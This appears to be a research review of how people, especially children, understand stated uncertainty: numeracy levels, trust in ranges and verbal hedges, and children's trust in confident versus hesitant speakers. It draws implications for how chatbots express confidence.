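Symbols that seem obvious to their designer may confuse other people. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a focus group that saw a table with plus and minus signs showing the direction each source of uncertainty might push a result. The least expert readers thought that the pluses and minuses cancelled out. A child who saw a picture of ten robots, three of them grey, could similarly conclude that three robots had disagreed with the other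 seven. The caption would have to explain that each robot stands for one answer.

### How many adults can use a number?

The best figures on adult numeracy come from the Survey of Adult Skills, run in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The table gives the average results for people aged 16 to 65, taken from *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

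| Numeracy level | Share of adults | What they can typically do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below Level 1 | 8.6% | One-step problems with whole numbers, shown in pictures or simple layouts with little text |
| Level 1 | 16.3% | One- or two-step problems with whole numbers, decimals, common fractions and percentages |
| Level 2 | 30.6% | Multi-step problems, somewhat more complex charts, checking simple claims |
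| Level 3 | 30.6% | Problems that combine several sources or conditions |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 13.9% | Complex or unfamiliar problems and, at Level 5, statistical concepts |

A quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below in numeracy, ranging from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. Weak reading often adds to the problem. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* counts everyone at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy, and gets 31% on average, 24% in England and 37% in the United States. That share rose over the previous decade in 11 of the 27 countries with comparable data, partly because of ageing and migration.

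The OECD's numeracy levels suggest which formats people can use. Someone below Level 1 may not be able to use "30%", but might manage "3 out of 10" with a picture. Someone at Level 1 can usually handle a percentage if the text around it is short and plain. These are inferences, because the levels describe numeracy in general, not the understanding of probability. Someone who can work out a 30% discount may still think that a 30% chance of rain means it will rain for 30% of the day.

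### When numbers help people decide

The case for numbers is stronger when they are judged by whether they improve decisions, partly because a number can be weighed against what is at stake. Suppose it costs a town £100 to salt a road, and an icy road would cost it £500. Salting then saves money, on average, whenever the chance of ice is above 100/500, or 20%. The road manager should salt if the forecast is "30%" and not if it is "10%", but she can't decide from "ice is possible". The threshold depends on the stakes, so the girl with the cough should wait for a parent even if the chance of harm is only 5%.

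LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a task of this kind. Over a series of trials, people saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk leaving them unsalted. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports a range of experiments on weather and climate decisions. Non-experts consistently decided better when forecasts stated the uncertainty, although some ways of stating it worked better in some situations than in others.

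This is compatible with the 76% failure rate on the mammogram problem because the two kinds of study define success differently. The mammogram problem has one right answer. In the weather experiments, people with an uncertainty estimate only had to do better than people without one, and understanding that 40% is riskier than 10% may have been enough. Most chatbot users need that basic ability to compare risks far more than they need Bayes' rule.

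### Does stating uncertainty cost the speaker trust?

Whether users would abandon a chatbot that admits doubt, as companies may worry, seems to depend on how it does so. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event with the help of advice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives some of the wordings. One adviser might say flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, another might add "I am not sure, but I think" before the same prediction, and a third might give the Cubs a "57 percent chance".

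People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who called one result "more likely". When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, they disliked "probably" from an otherwise confident adviser. The chatbot's reply about the cough syrup, "I'm not sure, but one more spoonful is probably fine", uses both of the wordings that people disliked.

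Gaertig and Simmons later found that stating a range can make advice more persuasive. Their 2023 paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, covers 12 studies with 17,615 people, most of them American sports fans recruited online. The fans predicted, for example, the total points in a football game, then saw a statistical model's prediction of 45. Some of them also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. They could then submit either their own guess or the model's, with a bonus for accuracy. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least somewhat more when it came with a range.

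The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so a range could make people more willing to follow bad advice as well as good. This helps advisers who want an audience, but it is less clear that it helps the people they advise, because calibrated trust requires telling good advice from bad.

Words and numbers also differ when the uncertainty is about facts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues had 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings across all three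 topics.

| What people saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement clearly lowered trust in the number, while the range had little or no effect. Part of the reason may be that people could see from the range that the uncertainty was small, about 5% either way, whereas people who read the verbal statement had to guess its size. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment, where some people read "slightly higher or lower", words still lowered trust more than numbers did.

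Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a range in a *BBC News* website story that said unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Among 1,531 readers, those who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" found the figure a little more uncertain but trusted it no less. Other results are mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions a study of COVID-19 deaths in which giving a range instead of a single number lowered general trust in scientists.

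A range that leaves trust intact is a success for a statistics office, but it might not be for a chatbot, where the purpose of admitting doubt is to make people trust doubtful answers *less*. The second experiment is more worrying. Van der Bles and colleagues made the range half as wide for some people and twice as wide for others, and the width had no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed. People noticed the range but apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide or narrow without anything to compare it with. If chatbot users treat confidence scores the same way, "60% sure" and "95% sure" will have much the same effect, so the scores won't help anyone decide which answers to check.

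### Choosing a format for the listener

For adults at Level 2 and above, a percentage with its reference class stated is probably good enough, and it lets them weigh the risk against the stakes. For adults at Level 1, a small count such as "3 of every 10 answers like this one are wrong" looks safer. Using "of every 10" each time makes answers easy to compare. For adults below Level 1 and children who have not learned percentages, a picture of the count with a one-line caption is probably the best of the three. The evidence for this last group is thin, since sports fans and college students are poor stand-ins for people who struggle with whole numbers. Readers who understand the picture may still not know what to do about the risk it shows.

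Caution is also needed with every audience because most of these studies are about risks in the world, such as rain, ice, disease and ball games, while a chatbot's confidence score is about the chance that the chatbot itself is wrong.

A percentage is harder to interpret when it describes confidence in an answer than when it forecasts rain, because people can imagine a set of days more easily than a set of "answers like this one". A user could easily take "70% sure" to mean that 70% of the answer is true or that 70% of the sources agree. The percentage also doesn't show how large an error might be. Readers can infer from an unemployment range that the truth is probably close to the estimate, but if a medicine dose has a 30% chance of being wrong, the right dose could be half the stated one or none at all.

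People may also judge a speaker differently when the question has a known answer. An adviser who gives a team a 57% chance of winning tomorrow's game doesn't seem ignorant, because nobody can know the result. But somebody knows the safe dose of a cough syrup, so a chatbot that says its answer has a 57% chance of being right is admitting that it doesn't know. That is closer to "I am not sure", the wording that lowered people's respect for advisers in the 2018 studies. The title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) suggests that listeners care whether a speaker is describing the world or their own state of mind. So the finding that people accept uncertain advice may not hold for uncertain answers to factual questions.

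Finally, people get practice at interpreting percentages in weather forecasts. Anyone who hears "30% chance of rain" all winter can check whether it rained and gradually learn how often it does after that forecast. Chatbot users seldom find out which answers were wrong, so they get much less practice.

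## When do children notice that a speaker is unsure?

Two-year-olds can't tell researchers what number they attach to "likely", as adults can, so researchers watch whom toddlers copy and whom older children believe. By these measures, children notice at about two that someone looks unsure, and they can use a speaker's body language well before they can use the speaker's words.

Brosseau-Liard and Poulin-Dubois (2014), in *Sensitivity to Confidence Cues Increases during the Second Year of Life*, had an experimenter show 70 toddlers how to use several objects while looking either confident or unsure. The 24-month-olds copied her more when she looked confident, but the 18-month-olds showed no preference. She then demonstrated another action and taught a new word, this time with a neutral expression. The older toddlers still copied her more if she had looked confident earlier, but her earlier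 manner didn't affect whether they learned the word. The starting age isn't settled, since Juteau (2025), in *How Do Children (and Adults) Interpret Confidence Cues?*, describes another experiment in which 14-month-olds already preferred to copy a confident person.

*Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*, a review of research on gesture and tone of voice, reports that unsure speakers talk more slowly and at a higher pitch, furrow their eyebrows, tilt their heads and shrug. Young children seem to find the gestures especially helpful. The review describes a study of Catalan-speaking three- to five-year-olds in which the speaker showed doubt through the word for "maybe" or rising intonation, along with a tilted head and raised eyebrows. Juteau reports that the children did better when they could see the gestures than when they only heard the speaker.

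### Which words children can rank

Moore, Bryant and Furrow ran a well-known test of the words themselves in 1989. In each of twelve trials, two puppets disagreed about where a piece of candy was, and one sounded surer than the other. The puppets swapped roles over the course of the test. According to Juteau, children aged four and up sided with whichever puppet was surer in that trial.

The review of gesture and tone also describes a later, similar experiment that compared words with pitch. Three-year-olds could use neither to find a hidden object. Four-year-olds began to choose correctly when one puppet said "know" and the other said "think", or when one puppet's voice fell at the end and the other's rose. Even five-year-olds found it much harder to choose between "think" and "guess".

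In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (2026), Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues suggest that children start using a speaker's spoken confidence slightly earlier, at three to four. They cite a 2001 study by Sabbagh and Baldwin, in which children used remarks such as "I know which one is the blicket" to decide whether to pay attention to a speaker's name for a toy. That study compared a speaker who knew with one who didn't, a wider gap than the one between "know" and "think", which may be why younger children managed it.

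The age also depends on the language. Japanese has particles that mark whether a speaker has direct evidence (*yo*) or is passing on hearsay (*tte*), and three-year-olds can use them to detect doubt. Children take longer to learn the Japanese verbs that mark the same distinction.

English-speaking children can tell "must" from "might" at about four. In a 1990 experiment by Moore, Pure and Furrow, children of that age also followed a puppet that said "probably" over one that said "possibly". But these children were ranking the words, and a child can know that "probably" is stronger than "possibly" without knowing that "probably" leaves a real chance of being wrong, which is what the girl with the cough needs to know about her extra spoonful.

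Leahy and Carey argued in 2020 that many children under four can't yet treat two incompatible outcomes as both possible, and that they imagine one outcome and take it for the real one. Part of the evidence comes from a game in which children try to catch a ball that an adult drops into a forked tube with two exits. Two-year-olds usually put a hand under only one exit, whereas most four-year-olds cover both. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe replied in 2024 that three-year-olds have more trouble thinking about possible plans than about possible events. Covering both exits means preparing two actions at once, so a child might fail even if she knows the ball could come out of either.

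If Leahy and Carey are right, a three-year-old who hears "it might be fine" may simply imagine that it is fine. She could still prefer confident people. When one adult shrugs and another doesn't, she can turn to the second without understanding that the first might be right or wrong.

### The two-informant experiment

Most of what psychologists know about children's use of confidence comes from one kind of experiment, which adapts the test of selective trust in accurate speakers. It usually has three steps:

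1. In the history phase, the child watches two people, often on video, talk about familiar things. One acts sure and the other hesitates.
2. In the test phase, the two people make conflicting claims about something new. For example, each gives a different name to an object that the child has never seen.
3. The child chooses. The experimenter may ask what the object is called, which of the two people the child would like to ask, or which of them knows more.

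Some versions skip the history phase, and the speakers instead show confidence or doubt while making conflicting claims. In *Individual Differences in Children's Preference to Learn From a Confident Informant*, Juteau, Cossette and colleagues (2019) showed preschoolers, for example, a picture of a bird and two videos about it. One woman said "Oh, I know!", sat up straight, lifted a finger and said that the bird lived in Asia. The other said "Hmm, I think", shrugged, looked puzzled and said that it lived in Africa. The experimenter then asked the child where the bird lived.

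A history phase helps show whether children see confidence as a trait of the speaker or as applying only to the claim. In *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (2024), Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues varied whether each speaker stayed equally confident, changed between the phases, or showed confidence only in the history phase. Four- and five-year-olds mostly treated confidence as a sign of how sure the speaker was at that moment. The results for two- and three-year-olds were unclear. If preschoolers treat chatbots the same way, a hedge on one answer sensibly won't make them distrust the next, but they also won't learn from repeated hedges that the chatbot is weak on a subject.

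The method has a serious limitation as a guide to how children respond to hedges, because the child has to choose between two people. Hearing each speaker alone, one child might believe the confident speaker 90% of the time and the hesitant one 80% of the time, while another might believe them 90% and 10% of the time. If they heard the speakers together, both children would probably choose the confident one, so the experiment would make them look equally discerning. But if a chatbot hedged and there was nobody else to ask, the first child would usually believe it.

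Evidence about single speakers is scarcer and mixed. Juteau describes an experiment by Jaswal and Malone in which three-year-olds saw odd hybrid objects, such as a key with some features of a spoon. If an adult said flatly "This is a spoon", children used it to eat cereal, although it looked more like a key. If the adult said "I think" and looked unsure, they ignored the label. So a hedge can make even a three-year-old stop believing a lone speaker, at least when the speaker also looks unsure and the child can judge the object by sight. The girl with the cough can't judge by sight whether the syrup is safe, so her situation differs from the one in the experiment.

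Gelpí and colleagues, however, cite evidence that young children may still accept what an inaccurate speaker tells them if they have no other source, or if another source is hard to get. In an experiment by Miosga and others, four- to six-year-olds looked through a clear or blurry screen and marked where something lay along a line. The children changed their answers after another person disagreed only if their own view had been blurry, and how well the other person could see made no difference to the size of the change. Nobody in that experiment hedged, but a child who ignores how well a speaker can see may also ignore how sure the speaker sounds.

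### Witnesses who disagree

A two-way choice also doesn't let a child say that both speakers are wrong. Baer, Engelmann and Kidd (2025), in *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives*, offered more than two answers to 92 children aged 5 to 10. Each child played a detective working out which of four monsters had broken the rules. The monsters were identical except for one feature that increased from left to right, such as the number of spots on their stomachs (9, 10, 11 or 12). Two witnesses, voiced by the same actor, each picked out a suspect.

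Confident witnesses spoke quickly and rather loudly, in a falling tone, and said things like "I remember!" and "I'm really sure." Unsure witnesses spoke slowly and quietly, in a rising tone. They said that they didn't remember, that they were guessing or "not very sure," and that "maybe" it was this one.

Each child judged 12 cases. In four, the witnesses agreed. In the other eight, they chose different suspects with one monster between them. In four of those eight, the witnesses were equally confident or equally unsure, and in the remaining four, one was surer than the other. A child who picked at random would choose any given suspect 25% of the time.

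| Witnesses | Suspect chosen | Ages 5 to 7 | Ages 8 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed | The one both named | 49% | 63% |
| Disagreed, equally sure or unsure | The one in the middle | 23% | 48% |
| Disagreed, one surer | The surer witness's choice | 54% | 60% |
| Disagreed, one surer | The one in the middle | 16% | 26% |

Even the youngest children followed the surer witness far more often than chance. When both witnesses were equally sure, children under eight chose the middle suspect about as often as if they were guessing, while older children chose it about half the time. From the pattern across ages, Baer and colleagues estimated that children beat chance in this case from age 8.4.

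In an earlier study by Amemiya and others, the witnesses disagreed about things like colour, and only children over nine reliably chose an in-between answer. Spots and sizes may be easier to average than colours like pink and orange. The younger children in the monster game may also have assumed that they had to side with one witness. Baer and colleagues raise the possibility that children first have to accept that more than one view can be valid, an ability that develops between about four and seven.

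Do children weigh a hesitant speaker's claim, or just throw it away? Baer and colleagues favour weighing, and they illustrate it with a jar of marbles. If one person confidently guesses 45 and another hesitantly guesses 25, a sensible estimate might be 40, which gives the confident guess three times the weight of the other. The monster game can't easily detect this. Suppose that an unsure witness picks the monster with 9 spots and a confident one picks the monster with 11. The same three-to-one weighting gives

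(3 × 11 + 1 × 9) / 4 = 10.5

and no monster has 10.5 spots. A child who weighed the claims in this way could choose the monster with 11 spots, and so could a child who ignored the unsure witness completely. Baer and colleagues suggest that future experiments include several middle options, which would help to separate the two.

A listener who discards a hedged answer, rather than giving it some weight, may lose a correct answer. Many answers have no sensible midpoint, though. If one source says that a second spoonful is safe and another says that it isn't, half a spoonful is not obviously the right conclusion. Baer told Dolan (2025), in *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*, that the study always had a reasonable middle ground and that real disagreements can be much messier. The children also came from a mostly upper-middle-class area around San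 Francisco, so the age of eight may not hold elsewhere.

### A weak preference that comes and goes

The preference for confident speakers is less dependable than group averages make it look. In the 2019 experiments with the bird and other pictures, preschoolers sided with the confident woman on an average of about 2.4 of four trials (60%), when guessing would give 2. In one condition of an experiment by Birch and colleagues, the odds of choosing the confident speaker were 1.21 to 1, a probability of about 55%.

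Juteau and colleagues also checked whether the same children kept preferring the confident speaker. In their first study, 48 four- and five-year-olds took an identical test twice, usually about a week apart. The correlation between the two scores was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the second study, 50 children aged three to five took two similar tests one after the other, with different speakers and pictures. The correlation was 0.24, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

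Some of this instability must come from the test. With only four trials, a child who guesses every time has a 31% chance (5 in 16) of siding with the confident speaker at least three times. Some children may have a stronger preference than others, but four trials are too few to identify them. A child's preference may also change from day to day. Either way, a hedge that works on average may have no effect on a particular four-year-old, or may work only on some days.

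Children may also follow confident speakers before they connect confidence with knowledge. Fobert (2024), in *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, found that school-aged children expected a confident person to be knowledgeable, but preschoolers didn't. Juteau reports that the older group, aged six to eight, expected someone who had named objects confidently to know more names, but not more facts. By that age, children's reactions to a hedge are at least partly about what the speaker knows, while preschoolers might just like confident people better.

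### Liking confidence or avoiding hesitation

When a child picks the confident speaker, she may be drawn to that speaker or put off by the other one. Two-informant experiments can't separate these explanations unless they include a neutral speaker. Stock and others included one in a 2009 study of what children learned about new objects. According to Juteau's summary, children accepted claims from confident and neutral speakers about equally and accepted fewer from hesitant ones, which suggests that hesitation put them off more than confidence attracted them.

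Juteau had seven- to ten-year-olds and adults each judge only one speaker, who was either confident or hesitant. This is closer to how people encounter a chatbot than comparing two speakers side by side. In both age groups, hesitancy stood out more and affected judgements more than confidence did.

This is encouraging because it means that a hedge can lower a child's trust. It also makes missing hedges more dangerous. If children treat a plain statement much like a confident one, they may believe a chatbot's unhedged mistake even when it doesn't express confidence. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch found in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (2014) that children get better at discounting confidence as they grow, at least when they have already seen the confident speaker make mistakes.

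### When only the words are left

Text has no shrugs, pauses or rising tone, so a child who reads a chatbot's answer doesn't get the cues that children learn to use first. But by the time they read well, most children can rank the remaining words by certainty. For example, a nine-year-old surely knows that "I'm not sure" is weaker than "I know".

A printed hedge is a much weaker signal than the ones in these experiments. Baer's unsure witness expressed doubt four times in a few seconds and sounded doubtful throughout. The woman who wasn't sure about the bird said "I think", shrugged and looked puzzled. A child reading a chatbot's answer may see "I'm not sure" once, followed by three fluent paragraphs, and has no confident second speaker to compare it with. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a single written hedge would affect her.

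People also show doubt without meaning to. If a father pauses for a long time, frowns and says "one more spoonful is fine", his daughter has a reason to ask again, even though his words contain no hedge. A system that communicates only in text shows doubt only if it puts that doubt into words.

Younger children who can't read may use a chatbot by voice, which restores the tone that text lacks, but the tone may contradict the words. If a synthetic voice says "I'm not sure" briskly and with a falling pitch, it sounds confident. A four-year-old is only beginning to use either cue, and it is hard to predict which she would follow. A device without a face can still say that it doesn't know. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* by Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, smart speakers said "I do not know" in an automated voice while a speech bubble showed the words.

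Wording for young listeners should probably rely on the widest contrasts in certainty. "I don't know if that's safe" is likely to be clearer to a five-year-old than "I think that's safe". If a chatbot used "I think" and "I guess" for different levels of doubt, many five-year-olds wouldn't recognize the difference.

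## When do children learn that a hesitant speaker can be the more reliable one?

A child who believes a speaker who says "I know" over one who hedges has noticed the hedge, but understanding calibration also requires judging how well each speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose two older cousins tell a girl where the cat is hiding, and both are wrong. One said "definitely in the shed", the other "maybe in the shed, I'm guessing". The next day they disagree about something else, and both say they are sure. Counting mistakes won't help the girl choose, because each cousin has made one. But the cousin who guessed has shown that she can tell when she doesn't know something, so the girl has more reason to believe her when she says she is sure.

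This inference is much of what makes hedges useful over time, because it lets a listener keep trusting the plain statements of someone who hedges the doubtful ones. Adults can make it. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later had adults choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom people believed depended in the end on how well a witness's confidence matched her accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

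### Two witnesses and a broken window

In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), Tenney and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to adults and to 5- and 6-year-olds. In the story, someone has hit a ball through a window. As Birch and colleagues quote the two witnesses, one claims to know that it was sunny, that the ball was red and that Tyler did it. The other claims to know that it was sunny and that Kenny did it, but thinks "maybe" the ball was blue. At this point, both adults and children tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything.

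The participants then learned that it had been sunny but the ball was white, so both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the ball. Adults switched to the witness who had hedged about the ball, while the children stayed with the one who had been sure about both. Children of the same age did no better in a version about new words.

The children in these experiments used accuracy and confidence, but not how well each witness's confidence matched her accuracy. To judge that match here, a listener has to remember what each witness said, how sure she sounded and whether she was right, and then combine all of it.

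That is a lot to hold in mind, which may explain why adults judged the witnesses as the children did when Tenney and colleagues gave them a second task to do at the same time. These adults presumably still understood that a sure witness can be wrong. So the children's failure may also be partly a matter of memory and attention, and it doesn't prove that they lack this understanding. The result also means that people who have learned to consider a speaker's calibration don't always do so.

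### Who looked inside the box?

Birch and colleagues made the problem easier by letting children see whether a speaker had any reason to be confident, in three experiments with a total of 662 children.

In the largest study, 502 children aged 3 to 12 watched a video in which a man showed two women four closed boxes, each containing a picture of an animal. One woman always sounded sure ("I know it's a rabbit") and the other always sounded unsure ("maybe a puppy?"). For about half the children, both women looked into the boxes before answering, so the sure woman's confidence was justified. For the rest, neither woman looked, and the experimenter revealed afterwards that both had been wrong. The reveal was needed because children in a pilot had made excuses for the confident woman, such as that she must have peeked.

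Both women then looked at pictures of strange animals and confidently gave them different names. The children chose between the names and said which woman they would ask about another animal. A child who understands calibration should prefer the confident woman if both had looked in the boxes, and the hesitant woman if neither had. The table shows how often children chose the woman who had been confident about the boxes; 50% means no preference.

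| Age | Both women had looked | Neither woman had looked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5 to 6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7 to 12 | 55% | 51% |

From about age five, the confident woman lost her advantage if she had no grounds for her confidence, but the hesitant woman gained almost nothing. These effects are small. Children also liked one of the two actresses better, and which actress played the confident woman mattered slightly more than whether anyone had looked in the boxes.

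The children's answers to "Who is smarter?" were more decisive. The odds of naming the confident woman were about 2.5 to 1 when both women had looked and 1.15 to 1 when neither had, a difference that emerged at about 4.8 years. When neither had looked, older children were more likely than younger ones to call the hesitant woman smarter. This doesn't show that they gave her credit for hesitating, because they may just have been avoiding the confident woman, who had bluffed.

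The other two experiments separate these possibilities. In one, 84 children aged 4 to 8 saw two confident women, only one of whom had looked in the boxes. On 58% of trials about new animals, the children preferred the woman who had looked, and 73% of the children called her smarter. So they did judge a confident speaker less favorably when she had no basis for her confidence. The evidence that this starts at age 4 is weaker. The 4-year-olds alone beat chance only on one-tailed tests, which are more lenient because they look for an effect only in the predicted direction.

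In the remaining experiment, 76 children aged 5 to 8 saw two *hesitant* women. Again only one had looked, so only the other woman's hesitation was justified. When asked what was in the boxes, children sensibly trusted the woman who had looked. With new animals, though, their choices stayed within three percentage points of an even split, and they didn't consistently judge either woman smarter. The 7- and 8-year-olds gave no more credit for justified hesitation than the younger children did.

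A null result from 76 children calls for some caution, but the scores varied little enough that the study would probably have detected a preference as strong as 58%. A more serious worry is that a woman who looks at a picture and still hesitates may have seen something blurry or unfamiliar, in which case she has done nothing wrong. Birch and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, but they recommend trying other methods. They tentatively suggest that children first trust confident people, then learn to avoid those who have no grounds for confidence, and only after age eight learn that a hesitant person may be worth listening to.

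They also describe an experiment by Huh and others that fits the middle of this sequence. Preschoolers heard a confident and a cautious speaker recommend different ice-cream shops. The children followed the confident speaker when both speakers were well informed, but had no preference when both were only partly informed.

### Accuracy, ignorance and dilemmas

Five-year-olds can prefer a hesitant speaker to a confident one if she has been right more often. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues tested 96 children aged four and five. Half of them first watched one woman confidently make obvious mistakes ("whales live in the ground") while another hesitantly got the same facts right. The two women then disagreed about unfamiliar animals, one still confident and the other still hesitant. The other children saw only this disagreement.

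Children who knew nothing about the women's records sided with the confident woman on 59% of trials. Among those who had heard about the whales, the younger half, up to just past their fifth birthday, chose her 49% of the time, and the older half 32%. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, since most children could say afterwards who had been right, the younger ones nearly as often as the older ones. The younger children may not have known that a speaker's record is a better guide than her manner, or they may have known it but found the confident manner hard to resist.

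Children may also trust a speaker who gives no answer at all over one who is confidently wrong. *Trust comes when you admit what you don't know* (Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh, 2022) describes an experiment with 4-year-olds from *What I don't know won't hurt you* (Kushnir and Koenig, 2017). One group saw an adult who said she didn't know the names of common things such as a ball, a book and a cup. Another group saw an adult who confidently got the names wrong, calling the ball "a shoe". Children went on learning from the adult who had admitted ignorance, and even learned new words from her. They lost trust in the confidently wrong adult so completely that they wouldn't let her tell them where a toy was hidden, although they knew she could help.

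The children may already respect people who know their limits, or they may simply have been avoiding the adult who called a ball a shoe. The adult who said "I don't know" never said anything false, so the result fits both explanations.

Older children sometimes think less of a speaker for saying "I don't know", even when that is the only honest answer. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, use the term "virtuous ignorance" for admitting that you don't know something nobody could know. As Birch and colleagues describe the study, children aged 5 to 10 heard two people answer questions such as how many windows the White House has, or how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world. One person always gave an exact figure, such as 809,343,573,353,235 for the leaves. The other always said that she didn't know because nobody could answer precisely. The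 children then said who was the better expert.

Only children older than nine chose the person who admitted not knowing how many leaves there were. Even the youngest knew that the leaves would be very hard to count, and harder than the windows, but they didn't hold the absurdly exact answer against the speaker who gave it. The older children may have valued the honest answer, or they may have just distrusted the absurd one.

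Children seem to accept hesitation at a younger age when the question calls for thought rather than knowledge. In a 2026 article in *Child Development*, Woodard, Severson, Lau and Birch compared questions of fact with moral dilemmas. They found that by about age eight, children take hesitation over a dilemma as a sign of careful thought, according to Shimek in *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust*.

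In an earlier stage of the project, Severson, Birch and colleagues (2017), in *Sometimes Hesitancy is Key*, had 44 children aged 6 to 8 each rate either a sure speaker or an unsure one. Some children heard the speaker answer factual questions, such as which of three animals has no blubber. Others heard her decide whether a hungry seal, sea otter or sea lion should get the last piece of shrimp. The unsure speaker said "maybe" to each of the three animals before choosing the otter. Children rated the sure speaker as smarter on the factual questions and the unsure speaker as smarter on the dilemmas.

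*Context Matters in Children's Reasoning about Confident and Hesitant Individuals* reports preliminary findings from a larger sample of 96 children aged 3 to 8. They preferred the confident speaker on facts but had no such preference on dilemmas. This is a weaker result than a preference for the hesitant speaker, perhaps because half the age range was younger than in the smaller sample.

### A model of what the listener infers

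Gelpí and colleagues modeled mathematically what a listener would have to infer, then checked which parts of the model fit adults and children. In their experiments, a machine plays music when the right block is placed on top. A speaker recommends one of two blocks, saying either that she knows or that she is guessing, and leaves. Someone else then tries both blocks. In the clearest version, the recommended block fails all six times and the other works every time. The speaker returns with two new blocks and says that this time she knows which one works. The listener must decide whether to believe her.

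The listener in the model can't see what is in the speaker's head, so she reasons about three hidden variables:

- General knowledge (*G*) is whether the speaker tends to know about this sort of thing.
- Specific knowledge (*K*) is whether she knows about a particular block. Speakers with general knowledge usually have it, and others usually don't.
- Self-knowledge (*S*) is whether she can tell what she knows from what she doesn't. This is speaker calibration.

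The calculation has four steps:

1. A speaker who knows about a block describes it correctly 99% of the time. One who doesn't know is right half the time, by luck.
2. A speaker with self-knowledge says "I know" when she knows and "I'm guessing" when she doesn't, apart from rare slips. One without it says either at random.
3. The listener sees how the blocks perform and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to *G* and *S*.
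4. She uses her new estimates of *G* and *S* to judge the speaker's next claim.

Here is a simplified update. The values that best fit adults imply that 80% of speakers have self-knowledge, and that these speakers misstate their certainty 1% of the time. Assume that the failed recommendation proves that the speaker didn't know. If she had said "I know", then

P(self-knowledge) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.008 / 0.108 ≈ 7%

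If she had said "I'm guessing", then

P(self-knowledge) = (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.792 / 0.892 ≈ 89%

The same mistake has lowered the estimate from 80% for the speaker who was confidently wrong and raised it for the speaker who had guessed. Now suppose there is an even chance that the speaker knows about the new blocks, and she says "I know". If she is the one who was confidently wrong, the chance that she knows rises only to 54%. She would guess correctly in half of the remaining 46% of cases, so her answer has about a 77% chance of being right. If she is the one who had guessed, the chance that she knows rises to 94%, and her answer has about a 97% chance of being right.

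In the full model, the confident speaker loses less credibility for a mistake, because someone who knew the answer may have misspoken. The listener also lowers their estimate of a speaker's general knowledge after any mistake, so the guesser loses some credibility too.

Gelpí and colleagues then removed parts of the model. Without self-knowledge, the listener believes every "I know", allowing only for slips. Without general knowledge, the listener doesn't use a mistake about one block to judge what the speaker knows about the next.

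Of 296 American adults, 97% initially chose the block that a confident speaker recommended, and 79% chose the one that a guessing speaker recommended. After the recommended block had failed every time, adults were less likely to follow the speaker's new advice if she had been confident about the old advice. When the evidence against her was ambiguous, her earlier confidence didn't clearly reduce their trust, as the full model predicts, because she could have been right but unlucky. In another experiment with 277 adults, when a speaker's first recommendation worked, participants trusted her equally afterwards whether she had known or guessed. Among adults, then, hedging reduced the loss of trust when a speaker turned out to be wrong and didn't lower later trust when she turned out to be right.

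Among 118 three-year-olds, 85% of those who saw no evidence chose the block the speaker recommended. Sensibly, only 19% of those who had watched the blocks perform did so. But about 80% followed the same speaker's advice on new blocks, and it made no clear difference whether she had been sure or guessing before.

The table shows which version best predicted each group's choices. The odds show how strongly the data favour that version over the next best, after a penalty for complexity. Gelpí and colleagues treat odds of about 3 to 1 or higher as meaningful.

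| Listeners | Best version | Odds over the next best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, one speaker | Full model | Over 2 million to 1 |
| 4-year-olds, one speaker | No self-knowledge | About 3 to 1 |
| 4-year-olds, two speakers | No self-knowledge or general knowledge | At least 40 to 1 |
| 3-year-olds, one speaker | No self-knowledge | About 1.4 to 1 |

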